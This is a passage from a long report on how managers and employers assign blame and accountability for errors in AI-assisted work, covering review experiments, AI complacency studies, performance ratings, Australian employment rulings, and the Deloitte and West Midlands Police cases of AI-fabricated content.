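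Across all managers, none of the changes is statistically significant by the usual standard. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 3, so a large overall effect on accuracy is unlikely. But only 76% of the AI-tool group correctly reported afterwards who had written the drafts, compared with 89% of the AI-employee group. Some managers evidently didn't take in the label, which would shrink any effect it had.

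Among managers with AI agents on their organisation chart, the AI-employee label lowered accuracy by about 7 percentage points, a relative drop of 16%. In a document with ten errors, they would catch about three instead of nearly four. The human-employee label produced no comparable drop, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the result. In the survey, 66% of these managers said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers.

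### How far to trust the subgroup result

If managers with AI on the chart were as common in the experiment as in the survey, the experiment included about 190 of them, or just over 60 for each stated author. The label's effect on accuracy differed between these managers and others at the 5% significance level, and its effect on costly review differed at the 1% level. Its effect on accountability differed only at the 10% level, so the 8- and 9-point shifts in accountability are the least certain of the main results, even though the explanation depends on them.

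Researchers who examine enough subgroups will eventually find an effect in one of them by chance, so it matters whether Wiles and colleagues planned the organisation-chart comparison in advance. The public preregistration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection, requests for review and several other outcomes, but not that comparison or the division of accountability. Both may be in the full analysis plan, which is not public. Wiles and colleagues do give a theoretical reason for the comparison, which is that people should take the idea of an AI employee more seriously where their organisation has made it official.

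Wiles and colleagues assigned the labels at random, but they could not randomly assign managers to organisations. Organisations that list AI agents on their organisation charts tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI. The researchers tested whether firm size, being in the technology industry or daily AI use produced the same pattern, and none did, which makes those explanations less likely. But something else about these organisations could make their managers respond to the label, so the study doesn't show that adding an agent to the chart would make a firm's managers less careful.

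Besides the label, the descriptions differed in how long the AI had been in use. Finance managers in the AI-tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Managers might reasonably check a new tool more closely than an assistant with a six-month record. This difference can't easily explain why only one subgroup responded, but it makes the size of the label's own effect harder to judge.

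### What the press summaries left out

Several summaries described the subgroup result as if it applied to everyone. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarises the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*, refers to "more than 1,200 managers" who found 18% fewer errors when the AI was described as an employee. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the figure in the same way, as does O'Donnell (2026) in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, an article for MIT Technology Review. The 1,200 figure comes from the survey and includes about 400 people who did not take part in the experiment.

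The 18% figure probably describes the same subgroup. In the March draft, the share of errors these managers caught fell from 37% to about 30%, a relative drop of 19%. The 16% figure refers to F1, which also counts false alarms. Across all managers, the share of errors caught fell by less than half a percentage point.

Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, likewise leaves out the subgroup, and adds that people in the AI-employee group worried more about AI replacing them. The March draft found no such effect in the experiment. It did find a correlation in the survey, where managers were more concerned about their jobs if their leaders described AI as a teammate or employee. The article in The Star is more accurate because it explains that the stated author generally made little difference, then describes the subgroup. Krass, in *Adding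 AI to the Org Chart?*, does the same, but also writes that managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work, although accuracy across all managers was practically the same for the human employee and the AI tool.

### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues coined the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between fault and consequences. One manager told them about an AI agent called Kevin. When something went wrong, colleagues would ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" They could warn or reassign a human employee, but not the AI.

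In organisations that include AI on the organisation chart, managers assigned themselves an average of about 51 points of accountability when a draft was attributed to an AI tool and 42 when it was attributed to an AI employee. The AI's share rose from about 19 to 27. Managers still held themselves more accountable than anyone else, so "blaming the AI" overstates what they did. But if a client complains, the organisation can't hold the AI accountable, and the manager who approved the document may have to answer for much more than the share they accepted. A manager who underestimates that risk has less reason to spend more time checking.

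Wiles and colleagues connect this to the distinction between formal and real authority drawn by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Managers have formal authority over a document because they can refuse to approve it. Real authority belongs to whoever has the information and initiative that shape the decision. If managers rely on an AI employee's draft without checking it closely, they keep formal authority over the document but lose much of their control over its content.

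The experiment doesn't show that feeling less accountable caused the weaker checking. Managers divided the points after the review, so some who had checked lightly may have played down their own role. A stronger test would keep the label the same and vary how accountable managers expected to be before they began.

### More requests for review and less checking

Managers who caught fewer errors were also keener on a further review. Greater trust in the AI employee alone doesn't seem to explain this, because it should have made them want less review, and the label had no significant effect on how confident they felt about signing off. According to HCAMag, Wiles's explanation is that these managers felt the work was "already not my job" and passed it along. Checking takes effort and makes the manager partly responsible for any errors that remain. Asking for another reviewer takes one click and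 shifts both the effort and some of the responsibility to someone else.

A more charitable explanation is that managers with AI on the chart asked for review more often under the AI-employee label because they had done worse than under the AI-tool label. The average manager caught fewer than half of the planted errors, so the reward rule made asking for review the right choice for many of them. Managers with AI on the chart made the right choice about 17 points more often under the AI-employee label. However, their requests did not match their own assessments of how they had done any more closely, so they may have chosen correctly more often simply because they asked more often in a task where asking was usually right.

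Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the extra review creates more work for somebody else and "excess overhead" for the organisation. The study's reward rule made managers consider whether they needed help, but most offices have no such rule. Managers rarely pay for a partner's time when they send over a draft, so their situation resembles the version of the question to which 98% said yes. The extra review is useful only if the partner checks the draft, and the partner may assume that the manager already has.

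### When nobody has to justify the check

Le and Kunz studied the expectation of accountability more directly, in six experiments with 1,370 participants. They examined AI complacency, which they define as intentionally not checking an AI's output even when it contains errors. In each experiment, participants imagined doing a service job, received the correct facts and then reviewed text written by an AI.

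| Study | What participants checked | The AI's mistake | What the study examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Four social media posts for a clothes shop | Round-the-clock opening in one post, free shipping on every order in another | Whether low accountability goes with complacency |
| 1B | A summary of customer feedback | Praise for colour options that was not in the reviews | The same question among 160 retail workers |
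| 2 | An email for a car dealer | An online-only offer that the email extended to the showroom | Whether excessive trust explains the result |
| 3 | A refund request | No mention of a missing charger | Complicated tasks and heavy workloads |
| 4 | A clinic's appointments | No time for a break that the doctor had requested | Working as part of a team |
| 5 | A letter about a warranty claim | Blame on the customer's power supply, despite a possible defect | Judging staff by results or by procedure |

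Some participants read that they were responsible for thoroughly verifying the AI's work, that a manager would review it and that they would have to justify their decisions. Others read that they were responsible only for basic verification and could send the work out without a manager's review. In all six studies, participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency.

The effect on actual decisions seems smaller. In Study 1A, each one-point drop in perceived accountability went with 0.30 points more complacency, and each extra point of complacency went with about 75% higher odds of approving the post with the wrong opening hours. Combined, these figures mean that a one-point drop in accountability goes with about 18% higher odds of approving that post, which would raise an even chance to about 54%. The instructions changed perceived accountability by less than half a point in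 this study, but by almost three points in Study 2. Complacency made no significant difference to whether people approved the two correct posts.

Le and Kunz assigned the instructions at random, but their main analyses use how accountable each participant felt. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their instructions. The link between accountability and decisions also runs entirely through participants' own reports of complacency, with no significant direct effect in Studies 1A, 1B or 2. The instructions also asked one group for thorough verification and the other for basic verification, so some people in the second group may have checked less because they were following instructions.

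Study 2 supports the idea that people can become careless without becoming more trusting. Participants who felt less accountable were more complacent but did not have a significantly higher opinion of the AI's expertise. Managers in the org-chart experiment likewise checked less without feeling more confident. Warning staff that AI makes mistakes may achieve little if they already know it and don't think that finding the mistakes is their job. Better tools could make the problem worse. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, it may cost organisations more to motivate people to oversee an AI that rarely fails.

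Working conditions also mattered. In Study 3, low accountability was clearly linked to complacency only when the refund procedure was complicated and participants also had several urgent tasks. In the other three combinations, the link was weak or absent. The consultancy's manager, with thirty pages to read in one evening, faced a roughly similar mix of complexity and urgency. In Study 4, complacent participants were less willing to oversee the AI's work if they were part of a closely connected team, but not if they worked independently. Le and Kunz suggest that team members assume somebody else is monitoring quality, which may also explain why managers pass on drafts they have barely checked.

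In Study 5, some participants read that the company judged their performance by whether they followed its procedure for reviewing claims, whatever the result. Others read that it judged them by results, such as customer satisfaction. Complacent people were more inclined to rely on the faulty letter when judged by procedure, but not when judged by results. Le and Kunz think that following a procedure can give employees a false sense of having checked. This probably depends on the procedure. A manager can tick a box marked "reviewed" without opening a single article, but one who has to record where they found each of the forty references would discover that three don't exist.

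## AI errors in performance reviews, discipline and dismissal

Using an AI tool is unlikely to protect an employee's rating when the work is faulty. In an experiment with business students, raters held a colleague slightly more responsible for a spreadsheet when ChatGPT had helped make it than when a friend had. Employment rulings on AI-produced work are rare. The closest ones, mostly from Australia, suggest that whether a dismissal stands depends more on the employee's conduct and the employer's rules than on the software.

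### How one error becomes a rating

Suppose two analysts at the consultancy, Lena and Omar, each write a research summary, and both report that text-message reminders cut missed appointments by 38%. The article they cite gives 3.8%. Lena's AI tool misplaced the decimal point when it summarised the article, and she didn't notice. Omar worked without AI and mistyped the number. At the end of the year, their manager has to factor these errors into their ratings.

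The manager first considers the outcome, which is the same for both because each client received a figure ten times too high. AI matters more at this stage when it produces errors that people rarely make by accident. For example, a reference to an article that doesn't exist looks like fraud, even if the analyst was only careless.

The manager then has to infer how much care each analyst took, because managers rarely watch anyone check a source. If Lena finished in an afternoon and Omar took three days, she may look lazy, even though the firm bought the tool to save time.

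Unlike Omar, Lena can point to a second cause of the error, but under the path model of blame, that alone does little to reduce her blame.

Finally, the manager compares the work with a standard, usually what a competent analyst would have done. AI can change that standard. If most analysts now write three summaries a week instead of one, an analyst who opens every source may look slow.

### Rating a colleague who used ChatGPT

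Magni and Tang (2026), in *The Bot Made Me Do It*, tested how AI use affects the penalty for poor work. They reasoned that raters might excuse people for calculations they didn't do themselves, or might blame them more for failing to check a tool well known to make mistakes.

The participants, 341 business students in Singapore with an average age of 20, imagined preparing slides about their organisation's finances from a spreadsheet made by a colleague called Alex. The researchers randomly gave them either a correct spreadsheet or one with misspelled months, unrealistic values and faulty calculations. They also told some participants that ChatGPT had helped Alex with the calculations and others that a friend had. Everyone had to work out simple financial ratios from the data, so those with the faulty version would run into the errors. Participants then rated Alex anonymously for the boss's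 performance evaluations, from 1 (way below expectations) to 7 (way above).

Participants rated Alex's responsibility at 5.20 out of 7 when ChatGPT had helped and 4.87 when a friend had. The more responsible they considered Alex, the larger the gap between their ratings of good and faulty work. Magni and Tang conclude that using AI increases the penalty for mistakes.

The increase is small, however. The reported coefficients imply that a faulty spreadsheet lowered Alex's rating, compared with a good one, by about 1.1 points at the level of responsibility typical with a friend's help and about 1.2 points at the level typical with ChatGPT's. The gap widened almost entirely because participants gave more credit for good work to someone they considered responsible. Each extra point of responsibility went with a rating 0.25 points higher when the work was good, but with almost no change (−0.02)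 when it was faulty.

AI use had no significant direct effect on the rating. Magni and Tang also don't report the simplest test of their claim, which is whether the rating gap between good and faulty work was larger with ChatGPT's help than with the friend's.

Alex had help in every version of the story, so the experiment can't show how raters would treat Lena compared with Omar, who worked alone. A friend can share the blame, as the human teammates did in the bank studies. Alex also never blamed ChatGPT. The students had nothing at stake, and an experienced manager who has just apologised to a client might react differently.

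Emotions seem to explain much of the penalty for poor work. Students who received the faulty spreadsheet felt less happy and more frustrated, and in the statistical analysis these feelings accounted for about 0.8 of the 1.1 points that the faulty work took off Alex's rating. The students reported their feelings and their ratings in the same survey, so the analysis can't prove that one caused the other. Still, the finding gives managers a reason to be wary of rating someone on the day a client complains.

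### Control and evidence of effort

The controllability principle, from management accounting, could help the manager to rate Lena and Omar fairly. It holds that employers should rate people only on what they can influence. Lena couldn't control how the AI tool summarised the article, but she could compare its figure with the original. Omar could control both his typing and his proofreading. The manager should therefore ask how carefully each of them checked the figure, and shouldn't mark Lena down merely because the tool made the mistake. If the firm gave Lena one afternoon for forty sources and Omar three days, she had less control over the error than he did.

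The second is the informativeness principle, which the economist Bengt Holmström set out in 1979. An employer who can't observe effort directly should use any signal that adds information about it. In his model, the employer sees a result and some further signal. The signal is worthless only if, for a given result, it is equally likely at every level of effort.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the manager believes 70% of analysts check their figures against the source. Those who check let a wrong figure through 2% of the time. Those who don't let one through 20% of the time with the AI tool and 5% of the time by hand. The firm's system also records who opened which article, and it shows the article as open for 95% of analysts who check and 10% of those who don't, since a few open it without comparing the figures.

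| | Lena (AI tool) | Omar (no AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong figure if they checked | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of a wrong figure if they did not check | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that they did not check, given the error | 81% | 52% |
| The same chance if the record shows that they opened the article | 31% | 10% |

For Lena, the third row comes from dividing 0.3 × 0.20 by the sum of 0.3 × 0.20 and 0.7 × 0.02. The same error is stronger evidence of carelessness for her than for Omar, because unchecked AI summaries go wrong more often in this example than unchecked typing. A manager could therefore have a sound reason to suspect Lena more than Omar without being prejudiced against AI. But if the record shows that Lena opened the article, she probably did check, and a manager who considered only the error would have misjudged her. If the tool made fewer mistakes than a person typing, the error would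 be weaker evidence against Lena than against Omar.

The two principles can conflict. Suppose the tool misplaced decimal points for ten analysts in the same week. Lena can't control her colleagues' errors, so a strict reading of the controllability principle would leave them out of her appraisal. The informativeness principle, which is fairer in this case, would include them because they suggest that something was wrong with the tool that week.

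Employers already use computer records as evidence of effort. Employment Law Worldview's *Working from home or hardly working* (2026) describes an Australian database manager who worked from home and kept joining online meetings late. His employer examined its system logs and found negligible activity during hours he had claimed as full work. The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, found that his dismissal was not unfair. Activity logs are less reliable when people work with AI, because low activity may only mean that the tool drafted in one minute what used to take an hour. A record of which sources someone opened is better evidence of whether they checked the tool's output.

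Rewarding results alone can also discourage people from looking closely at an AI's output. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans with help from an AI that predicted who would default. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations for them, which could reveal that the AI penalised borrowers who were female or not white. They avoided the explanations less when the researchers presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographics, which suggests they preferred not to know anything that might make a profitable decision uncomfortable. An analyst rated only on how many reports the client accepts may have a similar reason not to ask where the references came from.

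### Rating staff on how much they use AI

Some employers now consider AI use in performance reviews. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff that it would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. In June Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, a Microsoft executive, had asked managers to consider AI use when assessing staff. In November it reported that Meta would include "AI-driven impact" in its reviews for 2026. Amazon has reportedly set its engineers a goal for AI use.

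An employer can set a target for AI use and also hold staff fully answerable for whatever they deliver. Whether this is fair depends largely on how much time the employer allows for checking. If the firm requires Lena to use the tool, she can no longer avoid its errors by not using it, and the main thing she still controls is how well she checks the output.

Suppose a summary takes eight hours to write by hand and one hour with the tool, plus four hours to open forty articles at six minutes each and check the output against them. The firm still saves three hours. But if it sets workloads as though each summary took one hour, Lena must either miss her target or skip most of the checks. Under the controllability principle, the firm then bears much of the responsibility for the resulting errors.

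How much staff use AI is also a poor guide to how careful they are. An analyst who pastes in AI output unread can log as many prompts as one who checks every line, so a manager can learn almost nothing about accuracy from a high count. Measuring what staff achieve with AI, which is closer to how Meta describes its approach, reduces this problem, but careless work can still score well until somebody finds the errors.

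A usage target makes more sense as a temporary way to get people to learn a new tool. Some staff may avoid AI out of habit, and an employer can reasonably want them to try it. That is a reason to reward learning, but a manager can do that without treating heavy use as good work.

### Defending decisions that an AI made

Some employees must defend AI output they can't change. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić (2025), in *‘Let Me Explain’*, studied this situation at a German bank, a plant-breeding company and the human resources department of a consumer goods firm. They observed staff and interviewed them and their clients over several years. In each organisation, management had handed a decision to predictive AI, which finds patterns in past data, but left human experts to explain the results.

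At the bank, management told loan consultants in 2017 to enter each customer's details and let the tool decide. When it refused a loan, the tool produced a page of reasons that often puzzled the consultants. One couldn't understand how it could turn down someone with an above-average income and no debts for an "unstable financial situation". Consultants worried that customers would see them as unnecessary, so they kept the page to themselves and gave their own reasons. When a decision made no sense to them, they sometimes made up a plausible reason, such as a new income threshold. One customer was told he had a problematic credit history and replied that he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be an entry the customer didn't know about.

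If that customer complained, the consultant would have to answer for both the refusal and the explanation, although they controlled only the explanation and should be held responsible only for that. Management should answer for the refusal because it had chosen to let the tool decide. The consultant could have said that the system had refused the loan and that they didn't fully understand why, but an employer that wants this kind of honesty has to make sure that staff don't lose standing for it.

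Employees can get better at explaining an AI's decisions, as the seed sorters at the plant-breeding company did. The company's machines evaluated seeds and sorted them immediately, so the sorters could not overrule a decision. At first the sorters gave vague reasons such as colour, but the managers who arranged shipping wanted to know more. The sorters studied the tool's images, learned which patterns might mean that some plants would come up late, and began to meet the managers every week. The managers then used the sorters' explanations to answer buyers' complaints. The loan consultants had fewer chances to learn, because they usually met a customer only once and heard little afterwards.

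In the recruitment case, the consumer goods firm had evaluated its recruiters partly on how many of their chosen candidates passed interviews with senior managers. In mid-2018 it introduced an AI tool that selected candidates based on their personality traits, and recruiters no longer saw CVs or motivation letters. Mayer and colleagues describe the evaluation measure for the period before the tool. If the firm kept using it afterwards, recruiters were being rated on choices they hadn't made.

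Unlike the loan consultants, the recruiters openly displayed the AI's scores and graphs and presented them as objective facts, because senior managers had often dismissed their judgement. People can therefore point to the AI to gain authority as well as to avoid blame. But if a candidate turned out badly, a recruiter who had presented the scores as facts would find it awkward to call them unreliable.

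These cases show how people cope when they can't overrule an AI, but not how often this happens or whether anyone lost pay or a job over it. The tools also made predictions rather than writing documents. An analyst who can open the sources behind an AI's draft has much more control than a loan consultant who can't change the AI's answer.

### What employment rulings suggest

The Fair Work Commission decides whether a dismissal was harsh, unjust or unreasonable. It considers whether the employer had a valid reason, whether the employee was told the reason and could respond, and other circumstances such as length of service. An employer can therefore lose the case even if it proves that the employee broke a rule.

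The closest case to a dismissal over AI-produced work involved emails. Information Age's *Software developer loses case after using AI* reports that Fujifilm Data Management Solutions dismissed a senior Java developer in August 2025 after more than ten years. He had complained of bullying after a colleague said his work "caused more pain than gain". He then sent managers a series of long emails, drafted with generative AI, that added allegations of sexual harassment and breaches of company policy. The Commission found the emails combative and out of proportion, and accepted the employer's description of him as "ungovernable". It said AI appeared to have given him "a false sense of security" that the emails were acceptable at work.

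The Commission upheld the dismissal. It didn't have to decide whether blaming the AI would have been a good excuse, because the developer accepted responsibility for the drafts. He called the AI a "collaborator" and said he had reviewed and edited them himself. The decision also depended on his behaviour towards colleagues rather than the accuracy of his work, so it gives little support for the view that an employer can dismiss someone for one wrong figure in a report.

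A panel of the Commission later refused him permission to appeal. According to FairWork Mate's *the Applicant v Fujifilm Data Management Solutions Pty Ltd* (2026), the decision means that employers can rely on reasons beyond those in the termination letter if the evidence supports them. An employee dismissed for a fabricated reference might therefore also have to answer for something discovered later, such as using a tool the firm had banned.

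The Fair Work Commission has dealt more directly with AI fabrications when workers used them in legal claims. Its *FWC Bulletin* (2026) summarises the case of a machine operator who said his employer had forced him to resign. He relied on AI to "extract" terms from his contract, and some of the terms he cited did not exist. The Commission noted that he had signed the contract and could have read it, as it was not excessively long. He conceded that the terms weren't there only after a reminder that he was giving sworn evidence, and by then he had damaged his credibility. In August 2026 the Commission ordered a former employee of the supermarket chain ALDI to pay A$1,230 in costs for pursuing a hopeless claim with AI-generated submissions, according to CCIWA's *FWC makes stance on AI use in claims following cost order ruling* (2026).

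Unlike these two workers, a labour official in South Africa was doing his job when he apparently relied on AI. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that he cited a non-existent judgment when he allowed six former Post Office employees to pursue unfair dismissal claims. The Johannesburg Labour Court criticised him by name and said he appeared to have relied on AI without checking its output. But the court was reviewing his decision, not his employment, so its criticism doesn't show what sanction his employer could fairly impose.

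Rulings unrelated to AI give a better idea of how the Fair Work Commission might treat an ordinary AI error. In one case reported in the Commission's bulletin, the engineering company Downer dismissed a supervisor with 27 years of service after a drug test found traces of cannabis. The Commission accepted that he had broken company policy and that this was a valid reason for dismissal, but it found the dismissal harsh and ordered Downer to reinstate him. Downer had treated dismissal as the default, although its policy listed lesser sanctions such as a warning, retraining or demotion. It had also given too little weight to his record and remorse, and had not followed its testing procedure correctly. The deputy president who decided this case also upheld the Fujifilm dismissal.

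A consultancy that dismissed every analyst who submitted an AI fabrication could face similar objections, particularly if its policy said only that a breach "may" lead to dismissal. It would have to consider whether the analyst had a clean record, admitted the mistake and could avoid another with training.

Employers also need to tell staff about the rules they enforce. In another case in the bulletin, a landscaping company dismissed a supervisor partly for using a side door unsafely. The Commission found that the company had never told employees that keeping the door closed was part of its evacuation plan. It rejected all four of the company's reasons, found that the supervisor had no chance to respond to them, and awarded 26 weeks' pay. An employer that disciplines someone under an AI policy it never explained would have a similar problem.

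An employee's dishonesty makes the employer's case much stronger. In *Richard Carmody v Bureau Veritas Minerals Pty Ltd* (2025), a mining services company dismissed a project co-ordinator on the spot for alleged data manipulation. The Fair Work Commission ordered compensation because the company should have given him notice, but found the dismissal otherwise fair. Lena would be in roughly his position if she had altered the figure on purpose, but her employer would have a weaker case if she had trusted a faulty summary.

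### The employer's case and the worker's reply

Employers' lawyers at Quarles & Brady reject blaming AI as an excuse for errors, but they say employees often do so because of unclear policies, a lack of meaningful training or inconsistent governance. They advise employers to specify who may use AI and for what, and to train staff to use it. They warn that employers that don't address the problem in advance risk inconsistent discipline and legal exposure.

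A worker's representative could use all of this in the employee's defence. If the excuse is often a symptom of poor management, management is partly responsible for the error. The firm chose the tool, set the deadline and perhaps rewarded staff for using AI. An employee with no training in how the tool fails may not have known that it could invent an article or misplace a decimal point, and so had less chance to prevent the error.

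This reply is a persuasive argument for a lighter sanction, but a less persuasive argument that the employee wasn't at fault. Most professionals know, even without an AI policy, that they should check a figure before they send it to a client. Lack of training is a better excuse when the tool fails in a way that a sensible person wouldn't expect. It was also a better excuse in 2023, when the tools were new to most offices, than it is in 2026.

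Whether the firm had authorised the tool makes a large difference. If Lena used the firm's licensed tool as her manager expected, she can say she was following instructions. If she pasted a client's confidential data into an unapproved chatbot, the firm has a separate complaint against her, which would stand even if every figure were right.

Consistency is the worker's other strong argument. If Lena gets a formal warning and Omar gets an informal reminder for the same wrong figure, the firm needs a reason other than its dislike of AI. Records showing that Omar checked his figure and Lena didn't might provide one. The firm should also apply its standard to senior staff. A manager who approved the summary without asking about its sources also failed to check it, and it would be hard to justify punishing only the analyst.

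None of these arguments would help Lena much if her manager had asked whether she had checked the figure and she had said yes without ever opening the article. The AI would still have caused the original error, but it would have had nothing to do with her lie.

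## Who bore the consequences in three organisations

In three well-documented failures involving AI, the known consequences did not fall mainly on the person who used the tool. Deloitte Australia repaid part of its fee, and the partner in charge reportedly left. The chief constable of West Midlands Police retired under pressure, and a watchdog is investigating him and four others, including the staff member who ran the AI searches. Amazon blamed an outage on an unnamed user but has not announced any sanction. But employers rarely announce that they have disciplined junior staff, so cases like these probably make senior people look more exposed than they usually are.

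### Two predictions about who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even if they had little control over it. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this because the operator protects the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected and whose plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009.

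Dan Davies, a British writer on economics, describes nearly the opposite in his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*. In what he calls an accountability sink, a decision comes from a rule or system, and the people who hear complaints about it have no power to change it. For example, an airline employee may have to turn away a passenger under a policy someone else wrote. The passenger can shout at the employee but can't reach anyone responsible for the policy.

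If the consultancy with the invented references fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, it would dismiss the analyst and keep the same deadlines and review process. As an accountability sink, it would announce that a process had failed, and the health authority would never find anyone who had to explain why. Both could happen if the firm quietly dismissed the analyst and told the client nothing. Senior people could instead bear the consequences, which neither idea predicts.

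A sanction on a junior employee shows a crumple zone only if the employee takes more of the blame than their control over the error justifies.

### Deloitte Australia's invented references

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The final report, dated July 2025, cited books and articles that did not exist and quoted a passage that does not appear in the court judgment it named. Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the false references because they named colleagues whose work he knew, according to Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025).

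On 22 August, the Australian Financial Review asked Deloitte about four of the references. In a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said that generative AI tools had produced the errors. Just before releasing the report, its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI tool, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete the citations and put them in the required style. For the citations, the team had given the tool its source list and draft citations. Deloitte added that everyone on the team had received training, including on the need to check AI output against the sources, and that reviewers had corrected some errors but missed others.

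This explanation leaves questions open. A tool given a complete and accurate source list shouldn't produce a nonexistent book, so either the list had gaps or the tool changed the entries and nobody compared the two versions. The journalist also complained that the report cited an article about welfare automation to support a point about software design, when the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare. Faulty formatting could produce a wrong title, but it doesn't easily explain why a real article was cited for the wrong point.

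The client also disputed Deloitte's claim, in its letter to the Department of Finance, that it had informed the client of the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, replied that Deloitte staff had apologised at once for what they described as poorly transcribed citations, but had never told the department that AI was the cause. She noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and asked it to correct its statement in writing and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11.

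Deloitte's disclosure to the public was less informative. The corrected report, sent to the department in late September, mentioned generative AI in its methodology. In the covering letter, Deloitte described this as using AI to help analyse the system's code, which the department had agreed to, and did not mention the citation work. When *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported the change, Rudge called it a confession that AI had done the core analysis and said that nobody could trust the recommendations. Deloitte's September letter gives his conclusion little support, because it attributes the errors to the two publishing tasks. But that letter was not public when he spoke, and the disclosure in the report pointed readers to a different use of AI.

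Tadros and Karp also reported, from an unnamed source, that an internal Deloitte review had linked the problems to human error and reached no conclusion about whether staff had used AI incorrectly. The finding of human error fits the September letter, since people can be at fault for releasing an error that a tool caused. The lack of a conclusion about AI is harder to reconcile with the letter, because Deloitte had already told the Department of Finance that its investigation confirmed the tools' role. The source may have meant a different review.

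Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), which chief executive Joanne Gorton signed on 14 October, does not mention AI. Gorton accepted responsibility for a failure to follow appropriate review and oversight processes. This is a more serious admission than Deloitte made in September, when it said that staff had reviewed the output in line with its training and policies but missed some errors.

Deloitte refunded about 22% of the fee, and a department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that it had been paid. The technology news outlet Rest of World puts the refund at $290,000, but that is roughly what the whole contract was worth in US dollars. In December 2025 Accounting Times, citing the Australian Financial Review, reported that the responsible partner was apparently "retiring" from the partnership. It also reported that the Department of Finance was investigating whether Deloitte had breached the government's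 code for suppliers and had asked other agencies about the quality of the firm's work. Rest of World's summary, republished in June 2026, mentions no further penalty.

Little of this resembles a moral crumple zone. The firm paid, its chief executive apologised, and the person who reportedly left was a partner, not whoever had typed the request to complete the citations. But Gorton wrote that the firm was taking "appropriate actions" under its internal policies, which could include sanctions against junior staff that outsiders never heard about.

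The client's leverage was the main reason it wasn't an accountability sink either. According to Rishniw, the contract made the last payment conditional on a report of professional quality, so the department had a reason to demand an explanation and a specific sum to reclaim. An ordinary reader who relied on the report had neither.

### The football match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police recommended that no Maccabi Tel Aviv fans should attend the Israeli club's match at Aston Villa, in Birmingham, on 6 November. The recommendation went to a safety advisory group, which the city council runs to advise on public events. The force wrote in its report for the group's meeting on 24 October that Maccabi had last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023, but no such match took place. In a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions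 to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary reports that an interviewee said the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool (Cooke, 2026).

The invented match did not cause the original ban, which the group had decided on by 16 October after spoken briefings that did not mention the match. However, the group's chair wanted to consider the question afresh on 24 October and rely on the written report, so the error could have affected whether the ban stayed in place. AI may also have shaped the force's case in other ways. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs on the Home Affairs Committee, cites confidential evidence that some key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam came from a Copilot query.

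Cooke found many problems that had little to do with the choice of search tool. For example, the force claimed that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one Maccabi fan had ended up in a canal, apparently put there by a pro-Palestinian group. Some of the material in the report had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence had not been involved in preparing the report. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. On this account, Copilot supplied a fictitious match to people who were already too ready to think badly of the fans.

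Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told MPs on 6 January 2026 that the force did not use AI and that an officer had "basically Googled" earlier matches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision*. He also told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, but another interviewee described the match to them as "an AI hallucination". Later that month Guildford wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot. Steerpike, a column in The Spectator, quotes him as saying that he had "understood and been advised" that it came from a Google search, and that he had not intended to mislead anyone.

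Employees who blame AI for an error are usually trying to reduce their own blame. Guildford instead attributed an AI error to an ordinary human search, so the truth about the tool made his position worse. He may well have repeated in good faith what his staff told him, just as the consultancy's partner relied on the manager. But he was giving evidence to Parliament on a matter already under investigation, so he had much more reason to check than a partner has with a routine report.

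The Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said that she no longer had confidence in Guildford. When the MP Valerie Vaz asked her who had signed off the decision, Mahmood answered that the final decision on the force's recommendation was the chief constable's (Vaz, *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*). Guildford retired on 16 January. He said that a "political and media frenzy" around his position had become detrimental to the force (Jacques, 2026, *West Midlands Police chief constable retires amid criticism*).

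He lost his job but suffered little financial penalty. LBC reported that he was entitled to a full pension after 32 years of service. Wood (2026), in *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*, reports that he also received £57,800 as compensation for loss of office. The local police and crime commissioner's office said this was the contractual minimum, made up of three months' pay in place of notice and any outstanding leave. The figure is plausible, since three months of his £220,000 salary is £55,000.

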